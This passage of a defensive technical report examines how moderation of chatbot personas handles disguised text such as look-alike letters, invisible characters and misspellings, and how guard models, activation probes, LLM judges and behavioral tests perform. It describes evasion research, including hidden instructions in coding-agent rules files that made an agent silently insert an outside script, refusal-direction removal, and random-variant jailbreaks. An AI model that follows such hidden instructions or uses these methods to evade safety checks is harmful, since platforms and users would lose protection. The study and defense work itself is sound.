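"Casino" has the same skeleton with a Cyrillic "а" as with a Latin one, so a filter that compares skeletons catches the disguise.

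The filter also has to convert the words on its list, because a skeleton isn't always a normal spelling. The table treats the digit 1 as a lowercase "L", so "cas1no" becomes "caslno" and still doesn't match "casino". It treats "m" as "rn", which gives "modem" and "modern" the same skeleton. The Unicode Consortium warns people to use skeletons only for internal comparison, not as normalized text. The table changes between versions, so a platform that stores skeletons has to recompute them after an update.

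A classifier is more likely than a word list to produce such odd results, because it evaluates the whole converted text. Shill and Nandi compared the 1,861 entries in Unicode's table that map to basic characters with a 47-entry table that they had matched to a known set of disguises. On their main collection of documents, both tables reversed more than 99% of the substitutions. But the large table also altered 15.3% of the undisguised documents, compared with 2.8% for the small one, and raised the false positive rates of four of the nine detectors. The small table raised none of these rates and restored detection to between 86% and 104% of its normal level.

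On a second collection with different look-alikes, the small table reversed only 61.8% of the substitutions, while the large one reversed 98.0%. A small table is therefore a good choice for a classifier only if someone keeps adding the characters that creators use. *Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for evaluating transcription software, mentions a second Unicode list that could be a compromise. It contains characters that are often identical in typefaces designed to look consistent.

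The order of the steps matters too. The developer paultendo points out in *confusable detection without nfkc* that Unicode's look-alike table maps the long "s" (ſ) to "f". That makes sense for spotting deceptive usernames, but it turns "caſino" into "cafino", which no longer matches "casino". Running NFKC first avoids the problem. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the same developer counts 31 characters on which the two methods conflict.

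### Mixed alphabets

A filter can also detect that a word mixes alphabets without identifying the word. Unicode assigns each character to one or more scripts, such as Latin or Cyrillic, and the software checks whether all the characters in a word share a script. The characters in "casino" spelled with a Cyrillic "а" don't, so the software labels the word as mixed. The method makes an exception for Japanese, which normally combines several scripts.

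"Cas1no" passes a check for mixed scripts because digits are compatible with every script. A word written entirely in look-alikes from one other alphabet also passes, such as the Unicode Consortium's example of "scope" spelled only with Cyrillic letters.

Some legitimate names mix alphabets, such as "Toys-Я-Us" and "HλLF-LIFE", a stylized spelling of the video game *Half-Life*. Checking each part of a hyphenated name separately would clear "Toys-Я-Us" but still flag "HλLF-LIFE", which has a Greek letter inside a word. On a site full of fan fiction, a mixed word should therefore lead to a closer check rather than a block. The software should also test single words rather than whole entries, since the entry for a character who teaches Greek will often use two alphabets.

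### Spelling correction

To fix the remaining misspellings, software has to guess what the writer meant. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a small word-recognition model in front of a classifier that labeled film reviews as positive or negative. The model guessed each word from its first letter, its last letter, the set of letters in between and the surrounding words. Their attack tried changing single letters inside words until one change reversed the classifier's label.

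| Defense | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% |
| Training on attacked examples | 89.6% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Word-recognition model | 88.3% | 75.0% |

The version of the model in the table replaced every word it couldn't recognize with a neutral word such as "a". Another version passed unrecognized words to a larger model. It made fewer mistakes in recovering words (6.9% instead of 10.6%) but gave slightly less protection, with 73.0% accuracy under attack. Pruthi and colleagues explain that the neutral word gives an attacker fewer ways to change what the classifier receives.

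Replacing words with a neutral word such as "a" would be dangerous in a persona filter. A film review usually has other words that show whether the critic liked the film, but "cas1no" may be the only sign that a character promotes gambling, and the replacement would remove it. The attack also left the first and last letters unchanged, so the results don't show how well the model would handle "kaseeno". On a second task, detecting paraphrases, the neutral-word version lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0% because it changed correctly spelled names, which are also common in personas.

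*BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected scam emails that people had reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud between 2017 and 2022. More than 26,000 sentences contained disguised words, mostly written with look-alike characters. The paper compared five ways of restoring the original text. In the table below, the first measure is the share of words that were correct and in the right position. The second is the overlap between the restored and original vocabularies, which ignores word order.

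| Method | Correct words in position | Vocabulary overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike table | 55% | 66% |
| Image recognition of each character | 65% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 90% |
| Spell checker | 89% | 87% |
| Character-based model trained on these emails | 99.8% | 99.9% |

GPT-4o mini did much worse than the spell checker by the first measure but slightly better by the second. It sometimes rewrote a sentence instead of restoring it, and one missing word puts every later word in the wrong position. Newer language models would probably do better.

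The trained model's high score probably overstates how well it would work on personas. Scammers send the same message to many people, so the test sentences may have closely resembled the training sentences. Training data from Bitcoin scams would also contain little about dragons or starship captains. All five methods did worse on sentences that software had disguised, where the spell checker got 71% of the words right and the trained model 95%.

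Spelling correction can make text worse. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) reports that a language model was less accurate in some arithmetic tests with a dictionary-based spelling corrector than without one. The corrector had replaced specialized words with irrelevant ones. Zhu and colleagues found that neither spell-checking nor repair by a stronger model consistently restored accuracy on their misspelled reasoning questions. A filter may benefit more than these results suggest, because it only has to identify the general subject of the text.

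### Hidden text in rules files and skills

In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security reported that invisible characters could carry whole instructions to coding agents, as well as break up words. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes a rules file that looked harmless to human reviewers but contained text they couldn't see. When a developer asked the agent for a simple web page, the agent added a script from an outside site without mentioning it. Such a file affects every later session in the project and often remains when other programmers copy the project.

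Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, replied that the risk was the users' responsibility. GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, said users were responsible for reviewing suggestions from its Copilot assistant. But on May 1, 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning advises people to open the file in an editor that shows the hidden characters and check that they are necessary. This helps only people who view the file on the site, so a coding tool should run its own check when it loads a rules file.

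Later tests by Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, found that language models from two leading companies sometimes follow text that people can't see.

Skills are also text files, so the same check should work on them, though this is inferred from the file format, not tested.

Hidden text is the easiest disguise to defend against, because software can find it without interpreting what it means. Unicode publishes the properties of every character, so a short program can list all the invisible ones in a file. Most of them have few legitimate uses, and a long run of them in an English rules file has almost none. A platform can refuse the file, or remove the characters and show the author what remains. Coded words are harder to defend against because a platform can't ban ordinary words such as "library".

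### Damage to other languages

Removing every invisible character would corrupt some writers' text. Some Persian words differ only by an invisible non-joiner. The Unicode Consortium adds that the Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is incorrect without the same character, and that the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs an invisible joiner to look right. Many emoji also depend on joiners. Without one, the emoji of a woman working at a computer splits into a woman and a laptop.

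*enclawed* (2026) describes security software for personal AI assistants that removes both the joiner and the non-joiner from outside text before it reaches the model. This is simple and safe for English, but it would misspell those Persian words, which is why Graves warns against removing all such characters.

A better filter checks the characters around an invisible joiner or non-joiner before deleting it. Unicode's rules allow these characters only in certain positions, such as between two Persian letters that would otherwise connect. The rules don't allow one in the middle of "casino", so the filter can delete it there. They are meant for names and other identifiers and don't cover emoji, so a persona filter would need an exception for emoji. They also leave some room for abuse, because most of the sequences they allow in Tamil look the same with or without the invisible character.

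Look-alike tables can cause false alarms in other alphabets. The Russian word "сор" ("litter") has the same skeleton as the English "cop", so a filter that blocked "cop" would also block Russian personas that mention litter. The filter can avoid most such errors by comparing skeletons only when a word mixes alphabets or when its alphabet differs from that of the surrounding sentence. An English spelling corrector should also run only on English text.

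### Which version should each system receive?

The filter should check both the original and the cleaned text. Cleaning exposes a disguised word, but it also removes the evidence of the disguise, and a bad correction can turn a forbidden word into an innocent one. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a paper on weaknesses in systems built on language models, recommends checking both versions, recording which characters the cleaning changed, and raising an alert when it removes hidden ones.

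If N(x) is the cleaned version of an entry x, the filter flags the entry when

F(x) = 1 or F(N(x)) = 1.

Checking both the original and the cleaned text catches at least as much as either check alone, but it adds false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of allowed entries in their original form and 1.5% after cleaning, checking both will wrongly flag between 1.5% and 2.5%. A match that appears only after spelling correction is weaker evidence than one that appears after removing an invisible character, so the platform should send the entry to a stronger check instead of blocking it.

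Classifiers should also learn from uncleaned examples. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that cleaning helped when its detector was in use but hurt when applied to the training text, because it removed the disguised examples the detector needed.

Whether the chatbot should receive the cleaned version depends on the kind of cleaning. Unneeded invisible characters should be removed from the stored entry, so that the creator, the filter and the chatbot all have the same text. The other steps are riskier. NFKC would change Rosa's "(1/6)²" into "(1/6)2", a serious mistake in a probability lesson. Skeletons are unsuitable for reading, and a spelling corrector could change many of the names in a fantasy story. Correction could also help a dishonest creator, because if the filter misses a heavily disguised entry, the corrected copy may be easier for the chatbot to follow than the original.

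A chatbot's own tokenizer may also clean the text. *TokSuite* notes that some tokenizers apply NFKC normalization and others apply none. If the chatbot's tokenizer converts full-width "ｃａｓｉｎｏ" to ordinary letters and the filter's doesn't, the filter misses the word but the chatbot still processes it as "casino". A platform should test both systems on the same set of unusual characters, and again whenever it replaces either one.

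## Do trained guard models, large-model judges and probes hold up?

Besides cleaning the text to help a weak check, a platform can use a stronger check, such as a guard model, a probe on the chatbot's internal state, a large-model judge, or the chatbot's own refusals. These options can recognize many altered spellings that a word list misses, but good results on clean, familiar text are weak evidence of how well they will handle disguised personas.

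### Guard models on new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and others on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from published collections and 145 new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it labeled 91.0% of the published prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones.

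Most of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business, academic research or a routine question from a supplier, and they did not rely on misspellings. The guards did worst on requests framed as corporate work, getting 96.8% of them wrong. The test is therefore better evidence about personas that avoid incriminating words than about misspellings such as "cas1no".

Young's figures measure accuracy, which exaggerates the drop for some models. About 500 of the published prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guard that lets almost everything through scores much better on the published set. The paper's totals allow a rough estimate of recall, but only as a range, because Young doesn't say how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard got right.

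| Guard model | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, published | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard's recall was low on both sets and hardly changed, so the mix of prompts explains most of its 26-point drop in accuracy. Qwen3Guard's drop is real. Its makers may have trained it on some of the published prompts, or it may have learned their blunt style, but Young's test doesn't show which. Because there were only 145 new prompts, each accuracy figure on them has a margin of error of about eight points.

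Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may suit platforms that expect new attacks, because its accuracy fell least. But it also misclassified 34% of the harmless prompts, and a character site could hardly use a filter that made so many mistakes about honest creators.

Two of the guards sometimes answered a prompt instead of labeling it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Persona text might cause this more often because it tells a model who to be, but Young didn't test any. A platform should treat any output other than a valid label as a failed check and never as approval.

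### Guard models trained on disguised text

Developers can also train a guard on the disguises. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a guard for Russian and English with 0.6 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. About a tenth of its 464,092 training examples are texts that software altered, for instance by inserting symbols or replacing letters with digits. The developers altered harmless texts as well as harmful ones. Otherwise the guard could have learned that odd spelling always means harm.

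They then tested it on Russian requests, with about 345 harmful and 450 harmless ones for each kind of alteration.

| Alteration | In the training data? | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| All lower case | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
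| Replaced symbols | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Informal rewriting | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |

The guard still caught more than 86% of the harmful requests with each type of character change. In several cases, its false alarms increased more than its misses. The worst case was the wrong keyboard layout, where typing Russian with the keyboard set to English produces unrelated letters. People do this by accident, and the guard flagged a quarter of the harmless requests written this way.

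Informal rewriting, which changes the wording instead of the characters, caused by far the most misses. The test had no look-alike letters from other alphabets. It also left out three disguises that were in the training data: digits for letters, invisible characters and spelling by sound. The results therefore don't show how well the guard would handle "cas1no" or "kaseeno".

A mistake during development suggests that the guard learns narrowly. At first, the training software and the test software handled five Cyrillic letters differently when converting text to the wrong keyboard layout, and the guard missed 67.5% of the harmful requests. It missed 12.5% after the developers matched the two conversions, rebalanced the training data and made other changes, so the conversion may not account for the whole improvement. Still, a platform that trains its own guard should expect to retrain it whenever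 creators adopt a new disguise.

The developers added data in six rounds and changed the training method once, but they could not get the model to catch more disguised harmful requests while flagging fewer disguised harmless ones. Improving one repeatedly made the other worse. They used a 0.6-billion-parameter model throughout, so a larger model might avoid this problem.

A comparison with other guards supports that possibility. On the same disguised requests, HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 13% of the harmful ones and flagged 13% of the harmless ones. It had an advantage, because its developers wrote this test and used it while improving the model. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed slightly more, 15%, but flagged only 5%. Llama Guard 3, which is the same size, missed 38%, so size alone isn't enough. This same Qwen model caught only about a third of Young's harmful new prompts. It handles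 altered characters well but respectable-sounding requests badly, so a platform that tested only one of these would misjudge it.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro is about ten times as fast as Qwen3Guard, with a typical delay of 14 milliseconds compared with 153. The difference may matter in a live chat, but a creator saving a persona won't notice an extra seventh of a second, so a platform can choose the more accurate model for that check.

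Oblakov and colleagues kept one set of test dialogues aside until the guard was finished. It included 71 harmless replies that a chatbot had written in character to people trying to get around its rules. The guard flagged 40 of them (56%). The sample is small and entirely Russian, but a guard that mistakes role-play for harm would be a nuisance on character sites.

The guard's standard template silently drops any system message the platform's software sends, because it inserts its own policy there. If a site sent Lou's definition as a system message, the guard would judge the conversation without it, so the site has to submit the definition as a user message.

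### Probes that read the chatbot's internal state

An activation probe seems to come close to the ideal of a filter that interprets a text exactly as the chatbot does, because it reads the chatbot's internal state. It also needs very little extra computing, since the chatbot has already processed the words. However, the platform needs access to the internal state, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

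A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total exceeds a threshold. For an activation h, weights w and a constant b,

score = w · h + b.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained such a probe on 168,440 texts from 29 collections, about a third of them malicious. The probe took as input the activation of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message, when the model has processed all of it.

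On clean text, the probe caught 97.4% of the malicious messages at a false positive rate of 1%. The researchers then used software to add a few ordinary mistakes near the end of each message, such as a letter from a neighboring key or a period at the end of a question. Changing an average of 3.3 characters cut the share it caught to 85.4%, even after the researchers reset the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 1%.

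In a separate test, chatbots mostly still understood misspelled prompts. Another language model compared three chatbots' replies to clean and misspelled prompts, some with far more errors than those above, and judged that the chatbots had understood the request the same way in 94.6% of cases.

To explain the probe's losses, it helps to picture an activation as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A typing error hardly changes the arrow's length but turns it by an average of 43 to 56 degrees at the misspelled token. For comparison, the arrows at the ends of two unrelated prompts differ by about 35 degrees. If an arrow of length R turns through an angle θ, its tip moves a distance of

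2R sin(θ/2).

A 50-degree turn moves the tip by 0.85R, compared with 0.09R for a 5-degree turn. The probe's score can change in proportion to this distance, so a large turn can push a malicious message's score below the threshold.

Ten tokens after the error, the disturbance has shrunk to less than 15% of its original size. The chatbot can presumably use the undisturbed tokens around a mistake, but this probe takes a single reading at the end of the message, close to the errors. A more complex classifier reading the same token lost just as much recall, so the probe loses recall because of where it reads, not because it is simple.

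David and colleagues therefore added a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens after each message and retrained the probe to read at the end of it, where the disturbance from the typing errors has mostly faded. The software discards the added text after the reading so that it doesn't affect the reply. Recall was 99.3% on clean text and 98.7% with errors, a loss of 0.6 points instead of 12.0. The extra text added less than four milliseconds for a single request. Training the original probe on misspelled examples left a loss of 3.7 points.

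Errors spread through a whole message are harder to handle. The researchers also put a typo in every second word and compared several ways of reading the activations. The table shows how many percentage points of recall each probe lost.

| What the probe reads | Errors near the end | An error in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
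| Average of the whole message | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Whole message, with learned weights for each token | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Strongest signals in the whole message | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The 95% figure applies only to errors near the end of a message, which leave a probe that reads the whole message plenty of undisturbed tokens to rely on. If half the words contain errors, a probe that averages over all the tokens takes in all the damage. A probe that learns which tokens to favor can ignore some of it, but few tokens are far from an error. The disturbances also add up, with two typing errors in the same message leaving up to twice as much behind as one did.

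Someone disguising a persona would probably alter one or two telling words in a long text, which differs from both tests. If those words are far from where the probe reads, the effect of altering them will have faded. But an altered word may also be the only evidence of a forbidden purpose, whereas the software in this experiment chose words by position. David and colleagues cite earlier work in which deliberate changes to harmful keywords cut probes' accuracy from about 95% to 80%.

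Unfamiliar text is a bigger problem than spelling. When the researchers left one collection out of the training data and tested the probe on it, average recall at a 1% false positive rate was 38.9%, even without typing errors. The added text raised this to 47.2%. None of the 29 collections consists of chatbot personas, so a platform that used this probe without retraining it should expect results closer to these figures than to 97.4%.

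### What these rates would mean for a million configurations

Suppose a site has a million configurations, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are prohibited and 995,000 are honest. If the probe's error rates applied to this site, it would produce the following results.

| Condition | Recall | Prohibited, caught | Prohibited, missed | Honest, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 97.4% | 4,870 | 130 | 9,950 |
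| Typing errors near the end | 85.4% | 4,270 | 730 | 9,950 |
| The same errors, with added text | 98.7% | about 4,930 | about 70 | 9,950 |
| Unfamiliar text without errors | 38.9% | 1,945 | 3,055 | 9,950 |

Typing errors would raise the number of misses from 130 to 730. The number of legitimate configurations flagged would stay at 9,950 because the researchers fixed the false positive rate at 1%. If the threshold were left unchanged instead, that number might change too.

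The site's moderators would probably not notice the difference, because the number of flagged entries would fall only from 14,820 to 14,220, and about a third of them would be prohibited either way. But the number of prohibited personas getting through would grow more than fivefold.

The second row is calculated as if every prohibited entry contained such errors. If only a tenth of them did, the probe would miss 190. The 0.5% is also an assumption, though it is similar in size to the 0.3% of GPTs that Shen and colleagues identified as misused.

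False alarms are the bigger problem in every row. A moderator who spent three minutes on each of the 9,950 honest entries would need about 500 hours, which is another reason to send flagged entries to a stronger automatic check first.

### Whose writing gets flagged by mistake?

A filter with a 1% false positive rate can still flag some honest creators far more often than others. Suppose 4% of honest entries are in a dialect whose spellings the filter often misclassifies as disguise, and it flags 10% of those entries but only 0.6% of all other honest entries. Its overall false positive rate would still be about 1%, but writers of that dialect would receive about 40% of the false alarms.

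That example is hypothetical, and neither Young nor Oblakov and colleagues break down false alarms by dialect. The closest evidence is that informal rewriting raised HiveTraceGuard-Pro's false alarm rate from 5.3% to 10.7%, which suggests that a guard can flag harmless text for departing from standard written style. But those texts were altered versions of the same test requests, not writing by speakers of a particular dialect, so they can't show which groups a guard treats unfairly.

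How often a guard model wrongly flags harmless text also depends on the subject. In another Russian test, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged none of the harmless requests related to drugs, but 15.5% of those related to discrimination and 24.5% of those related to weapons. With 110 harmless requests per subject, the exact rates are uncertain, but the differences are large. A character who teaches the history of a civil rights movement could be wrongly flagged.

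A platform can measure dialect bias by collecting honest entries from writers of each dialect and calculating each group's false positive rate. The samples have to be large because, at a true rate of 1%, a filter would flag about three of 300 entries, and chance alone could easily make that six or one. Software that adds "dialect" spellings to standard text is a poor substitute for real entries, for the same reason that software-made misspellings imitated human ones poorly.

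### Large-model judges on system prompts

A large-model judge can use the rest of an entry to interpret an odd word, but earlier tests found that code words and repeated rewriting still get past it. Most of those tests used chat messages or social media posts. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a large model to help audit stored instructions, specifically the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products.

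Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each prompt eight times, once for each subject, such as privacy, manipulation or the handling of unsafe requests. The model had to copy out every relevant passage exactly, label it as protecting users or working against them, and explain why. It was told that missing a passage was worse than including an irrelevant one. Trained annotators then accepted or rejected its proposals and looked for passages it had missed. Three experts reviewed the results, and a passage counted as problematic only if all three agreed.

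The audit produced 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones, and 34 of the 88 products had at least one problematic instruction. The experts set aside another 29 passages as unclear, including some that told a chatbot to imitate a human or never to suggest ending a conversation. Both instructions would be normal in a companion persona. Better reading won't settle such cases until the platform decides what it forbids.

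Lin and colleagues don't report how many passages the model would have found or mislabeled without human help, and they didn't test disguised text. The audit is therefore evidence that a large model can help review long configurations, but not that it can review them alone or catch a creator who is hiding something.

Several features of the method would still suit a persona check. Asking about one rule at a time makes a long policy less likely to distract the model. An exact quotation lets software confirm that the passage exists, and it preserves a suspicious spelling for the reviewer. Instructing the model to treat the whole document as text to analyze, not as orders to follow, may reduce the risk that it starts playing the persona, as Young's two guards sometimes did when they answered prompts.

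### The chatbot's own refusals

The chatbot may still refuse a disguised instruction that every check misses. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) argue that this defense is fragile because many models' refusals depend heavily on a single direction in their activations. When they removed that direction from Llama 3 8B, its rate of harmful answers to plainly worded requests rose from 2.5% to 92%.

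To fix this, they find the direction, block it, and train the model to refuse without it. They then find the new direction the model relies on, block both, and continue for ten rounds so that the model learns several separate ways to refuse. Across five models and six kinds of attack, the average rate of harmful answers fell from about 28% to 1.6%.

The results on obfuscated requests are less impressive than they look. When all vowels were removed from the requests, harmful answers fell from an average of 3.5% before the training to 0.1% afterward. But the original models also gave harmful answers to about 2% of the same requests in plain English, so removing the vowels had made little difference. Requests in two standard encodings produced almost no harmful answers even before the training. Only harmful answers are counted, so a model that doesn't understand a request scores the same as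 one that refuses it, and Maddula's tests found that small models often misunderstand heavily altered text.

In a harder test, software tried up to 7,200 random variants of each request, with changes such as shuffled letters and altered capitals, stopping if one worked. Before the training, it succeeded on 98% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 82% of requests to Gemma 2 2B. Afterward, it succeeded on 14% and 12%. Most of the remaining successes came within the first 1,200 attempts, but even 1,200 attempts would be conspicuous on a platform that counts them.

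The training made some models refuse more harmless requests that sounded harmful. Llama 3 8B answered 92% of these, down from 98%, and Llama 2 7B answered 46%, down from 72%. Coalson and Hong tested models with 2 to 14 billion parameters that don't reason at length before answering, and they don't claim the method works on reasoning models. The harmful requests came from users, so the results don't show whether a model would keep refusing while playing a persona instructed to comply.

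A model also refuses only what its developers consider harmful. A platform may forbid characters that encourage gambling, but a general-purpose model probably wouldn't refuse to play a cheerful croupier. To enforce such a rule, the platform would have to add its own instruction to the system prompt, where it would compete with the creator's instructions.

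## Does testing the chatbot's behavior work better than reading its configuration?

Suppose a creator writes that a character called Vic "tells everyone to take their wages to the kaseeno". A filter that reads this entry has to recognize "kaseeno" as "casino". A tester can avoid this problem by building Vic and saying, "I've just been paid. What should I do tonight?" If the model understood the entry, Vic will probably suggest a casino and spell it correctly, since language models usually write standard English even when their instructions don't. If the model didn't understand it, Vic's answer will probably be harmless, at least until the platform upgrades to a model that does.

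Testing the chatbot's behavior doesn't require a list of misspellings, because the chatbot decodes its own configuration. The published tests didn't use deliberately disguised entries, so it is an inference that this helps against disguised personas. Unlike reading the configuration, testing reveals only the behavior that the tester's questions bring out.

### A test before publication

A platform could test each new public character as follows:

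1. Expand every rule into specific criteria.
2. Build the chatbot in isolation, with the model and system prompt that visitors would get, but without visitors or live connections to outside services.
3. Ask it questions based on the rules, and hold some longer conversations.
4. Give the questions, answers and criteria to a language model that acts as judge.
5. Put the same questions to a neutral character on the same model.
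6. Publish the character, or hold it for a closer check.
7. Sample its later conversations, and repeat the test when the entry or the model changes.

Rodriguez and colleagues automated much of this for OpenAI's GPTs. They found that short rules led to unstable judgments, so they expanded each one. For example, they turned the ban on GPTs for romantic companionship into four criteria, including one on encouraging emotional dependency.

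Generating test questions from a GPT's title and description may not work well for a disguised entry, because a model that doesn't recognize "kaseeno" as "casino" won't generate questions about gambling. A platform should therefore also ask every character a fixed set of questions that covers every rule.

The wording of the test requests also affects the result. One GPT in the study wrote monitoring tools when the request mentioned a legitimate purpose such as network administration. It refused when the request said that the people monitored had not consented, and complied again when the request did not mention consent. A test that uses only blunt questions can therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is for its visitors.

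Wei and colleagues, who tested characters on 16 platforms, started a new chat for each question and asked it twice in a row. Some characters open with a fixed reply whatever the visitor types, so a tester who asks only once may learn nothing. The judge should also check each answer against all the rules, because for most of the systems Wei and colleagues tested, 20% to 30% of the unsafe answers belonged to a different category of harm from the question.

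### How far to trust the judge

Rodriguez and colleagues compared their judge's labels with a person's on 40 answers and reported an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.975. (They averaged the scores for compliant and non-compliant answers, weighted by how common each was.) An accuracy of 97.5% means that the judge and the person disagreed about one answer. With only 40 answers, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 87%.

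All 40 were answers to direct questions. The team had also written indirect questions, which used role-play or storytelling, but people couldn't agree on how to label the answers. Three of the researchers independently labeled 15 answers of each kind, and their agreement was 0.826 for direct questions and 0.126 for indirect ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a serious limitation for character sites, where nearly every conversation is role-play.

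Wei and colleagues checked a different judge against 500 answers they had labeled themselves, and it had an F1 of 0.868. That score is probably a better guide to what a platform should expect, since the sample was larger and came from character chatbots.

Neither score measures the share of forbidden chatbots that a test would find. If five questions bring out forbidden conduct in 60% of the chatbots capable of it, and the judge recognizes 97.5% of those cases, the test finds 58.5% of the forbidden chatbots.

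Asking more questions finds more violations but also produces more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, a harmless character has about a 10% chance of at least one flag in five questions and a 33% chance in twenty. One flagged answer is therefore a reason to hold a character and ask more questions, but weak grounds for blocking it.

### Predicting which characters need more testing

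A platform that can't run a long test on every character could instead predict a character's behavior from its entry. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier to do this using features that visitors can see or infer, such as a character's popularity, occupation, personality and relationship to the user. A language model extracted most of these features from the tags, description and opening scene. The best version of the classifier identified the less safe characters with an F1 of 0.81.

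This figure makes the classifier look better than it is, because the researchers left out the difficult cases. They labeled a character "unsafer" if its rate of unsafe answers was at least one standard deviation above the mean and "safer" if its rate was below the mean. They excluded the characters in between, who would make up about a third of the total if the rates followed a bell curve. The classifier was worse at predicting particular harms, with a best F1 of 0.72 for unfair representation, 0.59 for adult content and 0.56 for defamation.

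In their conference slides, Wei and colleagues suggest that platforms could get better results by using the character's raw definition, which outsiders usually can't see. That seems likely, though they couldn't test it. Disguised wording could still cause errors, since the model that extracts the features has to understand the text. The classifier is therefore more useful for deciding which characters need a longer test than for deciding which can skip the short one. The paper also proposes using the classifier's predictions to warn visitors about specific risks and to show creators, as they write, how their choices may affect safety.

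### Conversations of several turns

*CompanionSafe*, from October 2026, shows how much a one-question test can miss. It used 1,300 settings, each with a simulated user, a companion character suited to that user, and a situation that might lead to one of 13 kinds of harm. One language model played the user and pressed for the harmful behavior. The model under test played the companion, and its prompt did not include the purpose of the test.

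The researchers tested every setting with ten models in conversations of one, three, five and seven turns, where a turn is one message from the user and one reply. On average, 9.8% of the conversations were unsafe at one turn, 19.7% at three, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven. The rate varied even more between models. At seven turns, it was 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9% for Qwen3-32B.

Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, only 16% did so in the first reply, about 56% by the third and 84% by the fifth. Five turns may therefore be a reasonable length for a routine test, with longer tests for characters that look doubtful.

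The choice of simulated user also has a large effect. On a smaller set of conversations, the rate was 18.7% when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and 5.1% when GPT-4o mini did. A platform that switches simulated users could therefore see its results improve without any change in its chatbots. It should use the same simulated user for comparisons over time and occasionally try others.

Juneja and Lomidze address a related problem in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), in which simulated users talked to the companion app Replika. A model playing a vulnerable person can drift out of character, so a second component scored how well each message fitted the person and the situation before sending it. The study produced 1,674 annotated conversations. Few single answers would reveal Replika's habit of supporting or mirroring its user, which the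 study found could reinforce harmful behavior.

*CompanionSafe* tested companions with ordinary character cards, so its results show how models behave under pressure, not how often a test exposes a forbidden persona. To test personas, a platform would keep the model and the simulated user the same and change the card.

### Can a guard model judge these conversations?

The same project used its unsafe conversations to train a guard model, CompanionGuard, from Meta's Llama Guard 3. The developers tested it and several other models on 857 conversations, 528 of them unsafe. They report accuracy and F1, from which recall and the false positive rate follow. If E is the number of errors and T the number of unsafe conversations caught, then

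F1 = 2T / (2T + E).

CompanionGuard's accuracy of 73.5% means it made 227 errors. Combined with its F1 of 0.775, that gives T = 390, or 74% of the 528. The table applies the same calculation to the others.

| Model | Unsafe conversations caught | Safe conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 44% |
| CompanionGuard | 74% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 36% |
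| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 47% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 46% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 23% | 9% |

GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest F1, 0.786, but it flagged nearly three-quarters of the safe conversations. A model that flagged everything would have scored 0.762, so F1 is a poor way to choose between these guards.

The test was unusually hard for the guards. Most of the safe examples were unsafe conversations cut off just before the first harmful reply, so they were often already heading toward harm. False positive rates would probably be lower on everyday conversations.

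The labels came from Claude Sonnet 5, which agreed closely with human reviewers when it judged conversations for a specific behavior. For the table, the same model applied all 13 categories at once, and it flagged 44% of the conversations labeled "safe" from its earlier judgments. The two tasks differed in other ways, but this is some evidence for asking a judge about one behavior at a time.

CompanionGuard did worse on a separate set of 1,391 real conversations. Its reported scores imply that it caught about 32% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 8% of the rest. A platform that relied on it alone to judge its tests would miss many harmful conversations.

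### Is the persona at fault, or the model?

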